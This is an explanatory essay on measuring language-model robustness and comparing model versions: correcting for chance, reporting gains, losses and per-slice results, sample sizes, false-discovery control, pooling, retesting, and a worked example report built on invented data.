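Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation*, checked 20 studies of how models lose abilities. At least 12 headline conclusions weakened, vanished or reversed after they corrected for chance or compared like with like. They could recompute task rankings from 13 of the studies, and nine of those rankings did not hold up. The table gives five examples. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with written answers, so its chance level is zero.

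| Study and cause of damage | Published result | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, longer prompts | GSM8K loses 34.2 points, MMLU 20.3 | GSM8K loses 48%, MMLU 70% |
| Shrestha and colleagues, deleted layers | Written answers suffer much more than classification | The gap roughly halves |
| Li and colleagues, 3-bit weights | GSM8K suffers more than MMLU | 42% against 38% in the smallest model, 34% against 17% in the middle one |
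| Marchisio and colleagues, quantisation | Mathematics suffers most | The gap vanishes in three of five settings |
| Liu and colleagues, quantisation | Harder mathematics fails first | Unchanged |

The first row shows why a relative drop alone is not enough. The figures imply that the model scored about 54% on MMLU before the damage, so the uncorrected relative drop would be about 38%, less than for GSM8K. MMLU becomes the harder-hit test only after subtracting the 25 points available by guessing.

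The audit has limits. Wang and Bagci read the relevant pages by eye, with errors of up to three points for values taken from charts. Most of the studies are about damaged or compressed models, not reworded prompts. The right chance level is also debatable when a model has to write out its choice, because a badly damaged model may write something that is not an option. When Wang and Bagci set chance to zero for all written answers in their own experiments, their finding that choosing from a list is more robust than writing the answer held in only five of eight models, fewer than the seven they had required.

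### Averages over models

Two models with the same score on the original input can score very differently on altered input. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on APEX-Agents with the original input. With altered input, Hunyuan's score fell 15.5% to 54.1 and Qwen's fell 43.1% to 36.4. On Toolathlon, Hunyuan's score fell by a larger percentage than Qwen's.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash are an even clearer example. They lost nearly the same share on Toolathlon, 24.7% and 23.6%, but on APEX-Agents V4-Pro lost 4.4% and V4-Flash lost 46.6%. With only 25 tasks per benchmark, small differences mean little, but a gap this large over 300 altered runs per model is harder to dismiss.

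The average loss across models also doesn't show whether their ranking will change. In the synonym test, Kostić and colleagues found both the largest average loss, 7.7 points, and the steadiest ranking on MMLU, with a Kendall's τ of 0.98 (1 means that two rankings agree completely). On SQuAD, a reading test, the average loss was 3.4 points, but τ was 0.93 and GPT-4.1 nano fell from 8th to 12th place. When they changed the sentence structure instead of the words, gpt-oss-120b rose from 14th to 9th.

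A ranking stays the same if all models lose similar amounts, however large, but small differences in those losses can change it if the models' scores are close. On one of SQuAD's three measures, less than half a point separated the models in 8th and 12th place, so a company choosing among them could have treated them as equal before any rewording.

### The mean, the worst and the best case

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues argue that how results are combined should depend on who will use them. A developer who can choose a prompt's wording cares about the score with the best wording, while someone whose users write their own prompts cares about the average. In their tests, models based on Llama matched those based on Google's older T5 when each had its best prompts, but fell behind on average because they did badly with many of the wordings. Those models are long out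 of date, but the distinction still applies.

The worst case is useful to a company that has to promise a minimum level of quality, but it gets worse as the tester adds perturbations, even if none of them has any effect. If every true change is zero and each measurement has a random error of 2 points, the worst of five perturbations will show an average loss of 2.3 points, and the worst of 20 will show an average loss of 3.7. Worst cases are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of perturbations and similar numbers of records.

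Worst-case robustness can be measured per perturbation or per record. If three perturbations each break a different 10% of the records, the worst perturbation lowers the score by 10 points, but 30% of the records fail under at least one of them. The first figure applies to a product that meets one kind of change at a time, and the second applies to a user who needs a particular request to work under all three.

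#### The best model on average and the worst for many patients

An average over people can also hide a bad choice of model. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), published by MIT, describes research that Olawale Salaudeen, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in December 2025. They studied chest X-ray classifiers, among other systems. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, although their average performance there was still high. Some models that improved diagnosis overall did worse for patients with an enlarged central chest cavity.

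Salaudeen's method trains thousands of models on data from the first setting, then searches the second setting for cases that the supposedly better models get wrong. The 75% is the top of a range that starts at 6%. It shows that a large group can do badly under the model with the best average, but because the search is designed to find such failures, it doesn't show how often an ordinary hospital would encounter them. A hospital that finds such a group should confirm the result on new patients.

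### A composite score, taken apart

Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, tested eleven models on summaries, question answering and data extraction for computer support. Their robustness score is

1 − (content change × quality change).

The first factor is the share of replies whose meaning changes noticeably after a perturbation. The second is the share of those changed replies in which any quality rating rises or falls. If 50 of 100 replies change in meaning and 15 of those 50 change in quality, the score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3), or 85%.

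The product is the share of all replies that change in both meaning and quality, which is a form of churn, and the score is one minus that share. The score would also be 85% if all 15 replies had improved.

Either factor can mislead when used alone. Bogavelli and colleagues call Japanese the hardest language because replies that changed in meaning were most likely to change in quality as well in that language. By the same measure, GPT-5.2 is the worst of the eleven models in every language, but its overall multilingual score is the second best because few of its replies changed in meaning.

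#### Which perturbation was hardest

The introduction to the study names multilingual and cross-lingual input as the models' greatest weaknesses, followed by changes in the order of the prompt. The printed means give a different order:

| Perturbation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Order of the prompt | 76.3 |
| Another language throughout | 79.2 |
| Input and output in different languages | 82.1 |
| Output format | 84.0 |
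| Typos, punctuation, tone and similar edits | 85.5 |
| None (same prompt twice) | 94.3 |

On average, models did worst when the order of the prompt was changed, but the weakest category differs between commercial and downloadable models. All four of OpenAI's commercial models did worst when working in another language, while six of the seven downloadable models did worst on prompt order. The introduction is therefore partly right about the commercial models, and the corrected ranking would mislead a company using one of them.

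#### What the overall score includes

For seven of the eleven models, the overall score is exactly the plain average of the six categories, including the one without any perturbation. That category measures how steady a model is when it receives the same prompt twice. Separating it from the other five changes the picture:

| Model | Overall score | Same prompt twice | Mean of five perturbations | Fall |
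|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 89.2 | 6.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 89.4 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6 | 93.9 | 87.5 | 6.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.3 | 93.5 | 84.9 | 8.6 |

According to the study, the small Ministral model is more robust than most larger ones. It ranks third by overall score, which measures how steady the replies are, but part of that score comes from its steadiness on identical prompts. It ranks only sixth of eleven by the fall from that level, which measures how much a perturbation adds to the usual variation.

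A format that fails completely can also be left out of the average. Gemma 3 12B produced no valid XML, but its reported score for output formats is 75.5, close to the 75.6 average of its other four formats. If XML counted as zero, the score would be 60.5. Mistral Small scored 35.0 in XML and averaged 85.3 in the other formats, and its reported format score is also 85.3. Both reported scores apparently give the XML failures little or no weight.

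Bogavelli and colleagues acknowledge that aggregation can obscure weaknesses in single languages and offsetting changes in individual records.

### When one average is enough

The best argument for a single robustness score comes from *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, in which Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine downloadable models on six datasets, from film reviews to graduate-level science. They asked 100 questions from each dataset in 24 ways, varying the wording, the number of worked examples, random noise in the prompt and the temperature. They counted a question as robust only if all 24 answers agreed.

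Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness across models and datasets. On the film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, 81% to 94% of the questions were robust. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that a model becomes robust at a task as it masters it, and that researchers may not need to measure robustness so much. This is useful for someone deciding which tasks to hand over to AI, because accuracy is easy to measure and identifies most of the tasks where answers will be unsteady.

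Wang and Bagci's experiments support averaging over kinds of damage for short answers. They damaged eight models in seven ways, including random noise, deleted layers and ordinary compression. Within a model, different kinds of random damage made 16 tasks fail in nearly the same order, with a median correlation of 0.90. If tasks fail in a similar order under each kind of damage, averaging over the kinds loses little information, but averaging over the tasks still loses a lot. The pattern did not hold for longer answers, and under one compression method, GPTQ, the tasks failed in different orders in different models.

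#### What the other 7.6% can contain

Even with only 7.6% of the variance unexplained, the typical deviation from the trend is 28% of the original standard deviation, because variance is measured in squared units (√0.076 ≈ 0.28). If robustness varied between cases with a standard deviation of 25 points, the typical deviation would be about 7 points.

Some deviations were much larger. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but 78% of the larger model's answers were robust, compared with 56% of the smaller one's. On MMLU, a 6-point difference in accuracy went with a 40-point difference in robustness.

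The 92.4% also depends on mixing easy and hard datasets, which differ widely in both accuracy and robustness. A company usually chooses between models for one task. On the film reviews, the models' accuracy varied by 2 points and their robustness by 13, so accuracy would have been a poor guide to that choice. This helps reconcile the study with AgentPerturb, which found only a weak link between ten models' general ability and the share of their score they lost.

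As in the gibberish test, a model that scores very low can also appear robust. In another benchmark that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues analyse, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score of 14 models on questions about financial tables (0.63), but its accuracy was 4%.

Sampling noise accounts for some of the instability. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time still has a 21% chance of getting it wrong at least once in 24 attempts.

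### What remains inside a cell

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tested whether any of their variations changed average accuracy. None explained more than about 0.5% of the variance in scores, which they take as evidence that the variations act like arbitrary noise. But gpt-oss-20b gave inconsistent answers to 44% of the BoolQ questions. Because the test compares averages, it misses changes that cancel out, so each cell of the table should also show its gains and losses, or its worst-tail degradation.

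A cell can also combine different perturbations, as in AgentPerturb's category for altered tool descriptions. For Hunyuan-3-High, adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered the success rate by about 5 points, while falsifying a tool's description lowered it by 21. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a false description produces no error message, so the agent carries on. There were only 67 such cases, and the groups contained different tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

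Token use can be just as uneven. Hunyuan's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average when the input was altered, but the median hardly changed. Most runs used about as many tokens as before, and a few used far more.

Within a single task, a damaged model loses some facts more easily than others. Wang and Bagci asked models to name the capitals of 78 countries and counted how often each country and its capital appeared together in a large public collection of text. Even among the countries that the undamaged model had got right, damage tended to remove the rarer pairs first in all eight models. The average score on such a task mostly reflects common knowledge, so it understates the loss for anyone who needs the rare answers, such as a doctor looking up an uncommon disease.

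## Writing a report that shows gains, losses and failing slices

A test that covers ten languages and five formats has 50 slices, and one of them will always have the lowest score. That score may reflect a real failure or chance. To judge which, a reader needs to know how many slices the tester examined, how many records each contained, and whether the tester chose the slices before seeing the results.

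### Choosing slices in advance

With enough slices to search, a vendor can usually find a language that improved and a critic can find one that got worse. The tester should therefore list the slices before the run, along with the size of loss that would matter. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that such choices influence the results, and argue for documenting them along with the reasons. NAAIMES, an international network on AI measurement, asks testers in its *Best Practice* (2026) to define what they are measuring in advance and to measure its components separately.

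Testers will still notice unexpected patterns afterwards, such as a run of failures on questions that contain dates. They should report these too, but label them as found later and check them on new records before anyone acts on them.

The list should include combinations of language and format wherever a failure might appear only in a particular combination. For example, a model may write good Korean and valid JSON, yet produce broken JSON when the text inside it is Korean. Testing combinations takes more records. Ten languages and five formats make 50 combinations, which need 10,000 records at 200 each, while a test of 2,000 records has only 40 for each. A company with a small budget can test only the combinations its customers use.

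### How many records a slice needs

With right-or-wrong grading and one reply per side, every delta is −1, 0 or +1. The average squared delta is therefore the same as the churn, and the standard error of the mean delta is

√((churn − mean delta²) / n),

with churn and mean delta as fractions. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. The table assumes a churn of 12% and a mean delta near zero. The last column shows how bad the worst of 20 slices will look on average if nothing has really changed and all the churn is noise.

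| Records per slice | 95% margin | Worst of 20 unchanged slices |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±9.6 points | −9.1 points |
| 100 | ±6.8 | −6.5 |
| 200 | ±4.8 | −4.6 |
| 400 | ±3.4 | −3.2 |
| 1,000 | ±2.1 | −2.0 |

A headline that one language "fell by 9 points" could therefore describe the largest chance drop among 20 languages, even if the model performs exactly as before in all of them.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, a slice needs roughly

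7.85 × churn / drop²

records. For a 10-point drop with a churn of 18%, that is about 140. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* works through a case equivalent to a churn of one ninth and a difference of 3 points, which takes 969 questions.

These formulas treat the records as independent, but a model that answers a question correctly in one language is more likely to answer its translations correctly too. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 questions, each in ten languages. When *Adding Error Bars to Evals* treated each question and its translations as one cluster, the standard error of a model's score was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 when it treated all 2,500 records as independent. This correction matters for averages over several languages but not for single-language scores, where each question appears only once.

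#### Four questions on military science

Xu and Wu broke down their exam results by subject. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on the whole exam rose by 2.3 points, but accuracy in Military Science fell from 54.5% to 27.0%. The next upgrade raised it by 16.0 points. Military Science had only four questions, so these changes are weak evidence of a serious failure followed by a partial repair.

Each model answered each question 50 times, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.5 did worse on these four questions. But four questions are poor evidence about military science in general, and because their deltas add up to −110 points, two of them could account for the entire fall. In the same upgrade, all four subjects that moved by more than 10 points had 16 questions or fewer, while the three with more than 50 questions moved by less than 4 points.

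*New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Repeating the same four questions more times gives a better estimate of benchmark accuracy but can do little to improve the estimate of generalised accuracy, which requires more questions.

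Small slices can still be worth printing if the report clearly marks them as small. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation in Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, bases its headline scores on 180 items. It will also show results for language phenomena that have about nine items each, adding intervals and a footnote about the small sample sizes.

### Checking whether a bad slice is real

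The objection that many slices make cherry-picking easier is sound. If 20 independent slices have not changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a change outside its 95% margin. Testing fewer slices would reduce false alarms but miss more failures. Testers have three better remedies, which they can combine.

#### Controlling false discoveries

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Xu and Wu applied to single records, also works for slices if each slice's p-value is calculated from its gains and losses. If only one of 20 slices stands out, its p-value has to be 0.0025 or less to be flagged. In a slice of 50 records, that takes at least ten losses and no gains, a fall of 20 points. The procedure prevents many false alarms, but it will usually miss a real loss of 10 points in a slice this small.

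#### Partial pooling

Partial pooling moves each slice's result towards the overall mean, and moves small slices furthest because their results are the least certain. In the simplest version,

pooled estimate = overall mean + w × (slice mean − overall mean),

w = B² / (B² + SE²),

where B is the typical spread of true changes between slices and SE is the slice's standard error. Suppose the overall mean delta is −1, B is 3 points and one slice shows −12. With 50 records at 12% churn, w is 0.27 and the pooled estimate is −4.0. With 1,000 records, w is 0.88 and the estimate is −10.7.

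Pooled estimates are good for deciding which slices to investigate first. They are less suitable for concluding that a slice has not failed, because pooling assumes that true changes vary smoothly around the mean. If robustness collapses in one language and doesn't change in the others, pooling will make the collapse look milder than it is, so the report should also print the unpooled result.

NIST recommends a related family of methods, generalised linear mixed models, which can also show variation that an average hides. For example, a group of language models scored about 83% on both simple table questions and logic questions. Their results varied more between table questions than between logic questions, but they were more consistent when answering the same table question repeatedly.

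#### Testing again on fresh records

The most convincing way to check a suspicious slice is to retest it with new questions. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) examined rules for deciding, case by case, whether an AI agent should load a "skill", a package of extra instructions. On the trials that had guided those decisions, three rules beat always loading the skill by 1.7 to 2.8 points. But the same rules appeared to gain 3.5 to 6.1 points on shuffled data in which skills had no effect. On fresh trials, no rule produced a significant gain, and choosing whichever option had done better earlier lost 1.65 points.

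The false gain is easy to reproduce. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time, with or without the skill. Without the skill, it will succeed in all three trials in 34% of cases. In those cases, the rule leaves the skill off and is scored at 100%, 30 points above the true success rate. Averaged over all cases, that is a gain of about 10 points from luck alone.

A company would make the same mistake if it went back to its old model in every slice where the new one scored lower. Some of those scores were low only by chance and would rise on a retest.

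### Small subsets can miss the weak slices

Many testers save money by running a small part of a large test. Developers of such subsets usually check that models keep roughly the same scores and ranking, but in *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (November 2026), Chenxin Liu and colleagues found that a subset can pass this check and still miss a model's weaknesses. They used eight multilingual tests with 40 to 42 models each, sorted the questions into as many as 35 groups by the ability required, and checked how many of each model's three weakest groups a subset could identify.

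| Method, using 10% of the questions | Correlation with the full ranking | Weakest groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.94 | 41% |
| tinyBenchmarks, the best at preserving rankings | 0.96 | 63% |
| DiagAnchor, the study's own method | 0.94 | 72% |

Random choice and DiagAnchor preserved the ranking almost equally well, but DiagAnchor found far more of the weak groups. It takes at least one question from every group when the budget allows, and uses earlier models' answers to estimate the results on questions it leaves out. Giving all groups equal weight, instead of giving larger groups proportionally more questions, raised the share of weak groups found from 65% to 75%.

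DiagAnchor had a smaller advantage in finding weak languages. It identified 64% of each model's three weakest languages, compared with 52% for a random tenth of the questions.

Some groups are small even in the full test, so the "true" weakest groups may partly reflect chance, and the study reports no significance tests. The comparison also covers only low scores, not losses after a change. Losses are probably harder to find in a subset, because a change in score combines the errors of two scores.

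Other subsets have similar problems. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) offers a 40-task version of its test that largely preserves the ranking, but scores on it differ from the full scores by up to 11.1 points. According to *HoloCosm* (2026), subsets chosen to preserve one measure often do worse than random ones on other measures. A subset that gives the right accuracy may therefore give the wrong rate of parse failures. Teams can sensibly use a subset for weekly checks and the full set of slices before a release.

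### Differences in the mix of cases

Even a large, confirmed gap between two slices may not be caused by the property that defines them. Suppose a new model loses 2 points on simple requests and 12 on complex ones, in both German and Korean. If 20% of the German requests and 80% of the Korean ones are complex, the average loss is 4 points in German and 10 in Korean, even though the language itself makes no difference.

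Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that such gaps are normal even for an ideal prediction model tested on representative data. They suggest also comparing the slice with the whole test, weighted to have the same mix of cases. In the example, a German average weighted to 80% complex requests would also show a loss of 10 points, so the mix explains the gap.

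Evaluators have to check each time how much of the gap between groups the mix of examples explains. Pfohl and colleagues used US census data to predict people's income and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance.

Parallel records avoid this problem for languages and formats because every slice contains the same questions. The problem remains for slices of real traffic, such as customer types.

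A gap can do harm even when it has been explained. The Korean customers in the example still lose 10 points, and the company should fix its handling of complex requests rather than its Korean. Pfohl and colleagues warn that weighting cannot show whether a model was poorly trained or the cases are difficult for any model.

Selection is harder to correct. If the test contains only requests that customers rated, and Korean customers tend to leave without a rating when the assistant fails, the worst Korean failures will be missing. Both the plain and the weighted comparisons can then mislead unless the tester knows how records entered the test.

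### A one-page report

The following report uses invented data. A company wants to replace the model behind its help desk. It puts the same 200 questions to the old and new versions in four languages and three formats, for 2,400 records, and gives every combination equal weight. Each version answers once, and the old version then answers again to provide a noise floor. For a random 480 records, the company collects ten replies from each version to measure the worst-tail loss.

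| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, old and new | 82.0% and 81.7% |
| Mean delta | −0.3 points (95% interval −2.3 to +1.7) |
| Losses | 178 records (7.4%) |
| Gains | 171 records (7.1%) |
| Churn | 14.5% |
| Noise floor for churn | 11.5% |
| Worst-10% loss, from split samples | 31 points |
| Parse failures, old and new | 9 and 57 |

The interval allows for the fact that each question appears in twelve versions. Without that correction it would be about a quarter narrower.

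The next table gives the mean delta in points, followed by the numbers of lost and gained records. Each combination has 200 records.

| Language | Plain text | Markdown | JSON | All formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +3.0 (8 / 14) | +2.5 (9 / 14) | +3.0 (9 / 15) | +2.8 (26 / 43) |
| Spanish | +2.5 (10 / 15) | +2.0 (11 / 15) | +2.0 (10 / 14) | +2.2 (31 / 44) |
| Hindi | +2.0 (12 / 16) | +1.0 (13 / 15) | −2.5 (17 / 12) | +0.2 (42 / 43) |
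| Korean | +2.5 (12 / 17) | +1.5 (13 / 16) | −23.0 (54 / 8) | −6.3 (79 / 41) |
| All languages | +2.5 (42 / 62) | +1.8 (46 / 60) | −5.1 (90 / 49) | −0.3 (178 / 171) |

The individual cells show one severe problem, with the combination of Korean and JSON. The new version is slightly better at Korean in the other two formats and at JSON in English and Spanish. The right-hand column and the bottom row instead suggest two moderate problems, one with Korean and one with JSON.

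Only two combinations got worse, and the report gives details of both:

| Slice | Accuracy | 95% interval of the mean delta | p-value | Parse failures | Retest on 400 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, JSON | 74.0% to 51.0% | −30.0 to −16.0 | Below 0.0001 | 3 to 45 | −19.5 (−24.4 to −14.6) |
| Hindi, JSON | 75.0% to 72.5% | −7.8 to +2.8 | 0.46 | 3 to 9 | Not done |

Korean JSON is the only slice whose change remains significant after correction for twelve comparisons. Its loss shrinks to 4.0 points under lenient scoring, so most of the loss comes from the layout.

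A single parse-failure rate is also not enough, because the new version's rate is 2.4% overall but 22.5% in Korean JSON. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) similarly recommends that tests asking models to state their confidence report the share of readable statements for each combination, not one figure per model.

Finally, the report shows some of the largest losses:

| Record | Right before | Right after | What goes wrong |
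|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, JSON: refund for a double charge | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | A stray quotation mark breaks the JSON |
| Korean, JSON: change of delivery address | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | The model translates the field names into Korean |
| English, plain text: cancelling a free trial | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | The reply gives the wrong deadline |

The company picked these records for their large losses, then collected ten new replies from each version so that chance variation in the original replies would not affect the counts. The third example, a wrong deadline that could cost customers money, would be easy to miss in the tables because English improved overall.

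A short note below the tables should give the exact model versions, settings, dates and number of replies. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a reporting standard for AI tools that write software, includes this kind of information because a vendor may change a service without changing the model's name. Ortin also asks testers to report separately how much results vary between runs and how precise the estimated average is. More runs narrow the interval around the average but don't make the model's results vary less.

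### A rule for accepting or rejecting the change

A manager who has to approve the new version may ask for one number. The decision does need a single outcome, but a rule can produce it from several numbers. Before the test, the company sets the largest loss it can accept, for example 3 points overall and 10 points in any combination of language and format. It then compares the 95% intervals with these limits:

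| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every interval lies entirely above its limit | Accept |
| An interval lies entirely below its limit, and a retest on fresh records confirms it | Reject, at least for that slice |
| Anything else | Collect more records |

In the example, the overall result passes because the lower end of its interval is −2.3, above the limit of −3. Hindi JSON also passes, with a lower end of −7.8 against a limit of −10. All the other combinations pass except Korean JSON, which fails both the first test and the retest. The company can keep the old version for Korean JSON and adopt the new one everywhere else, where the mean delta is +1.8. It can also fix the format problem and test again.

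A more common rule is to accept a change if no slice shows a significant loss. Smaller tests make that rule easier to pass. With 50 records and a churn of about 14%, the test would miss a real loss of 5 points more than four times in five. Under the rule in the table, a small slice's wide interval forces the company to collect more data.

Every slice has to pass, so adding slices does not make it easier for a bad version to pass. A slice whose true loss is at the limit has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. More slices do increase the risk of a false alarm, so a rejection requires a retest.

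When a result is unclear, the tester can use Ortin's adaptive sampling to collect more data. The tester sets a target width for the interval and keeps sampling until the interval is that narrow or the budget runs out. The stopping point should depend on the width, not on whether the result looks good, because otherwise the tester could stop when the result looks good by chance.

The limits depend on the harm a failure could cause. A 10-point loss may be tolerable in restaurant suggestions but not in advice on medicines, where one confirmed dangerous reply could be enough to reject a version.

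The company can also test the rule. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines limits fixed in advance with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Two runs of the old version should pass the company's rule, and a deliberately damaged version should fail.

### Judging someone else's report

A review of 445 benchmark articles, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Existing guidance addresses different parts of the problem. NAAIMES covers planning and running tests but not interpreting the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks authors to tie their conclusions to decision criteria set beforehand.

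For comparisons of two models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* suggests a table with the average difference, its paired standard error, a 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. Such a table does not list gains and losses, but readers can often work them out. If each model gave one right-or-wrong reply per record and the standard error is not clustered, then

churn = n × SE² + mean delta².

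That paper gives an invented example with 5,000 questions, a difference of 2.5 points and a standard error of 0.7 points. If the example meets those conditions, the churn is about 25%, with roughly 13.5% gains and 11% losses. These figures are approximate because the standard error is rounded.

A reader can check the rest with the following questions:

| Question | Risk if the answer is no or missing |
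|---|---|
| Did both versions answer the same records? | The difference may come from the questions |
| Does the report give gains and losses separately, as shares of all records? | Large changes may cancel out |
| Did the tester run the baseline twice? | The churn may be ordinary randomness |
| Does each slice have a record count and an interval? | The worst slice may just be the unluckiest |
| Did the tester choose the slices in advance and say how many there were? | The report may show only convenient ones |
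| Did the worst slices get a retest on new records? | The losses may shrink or vanish |
| Do parse failures and refusals count as failures, and does the report list them by slice? | A broken format may look accurate |
| Do the slices include the languages and formats you will use, in combination? | The failure may lie in an untested combination |
| If the test is a subset, did its designers check that it finds weak slices? | It may preserve only the ranking |
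| Do slices of real traffic contain a similar mix of cases? | The gap may have a different cause |
| Did the tester set the acceptable loss before the run? | The limit may have moved to fit the result |
| Can you read the records with the largest losses? | You cannot judge how much harm they would do |
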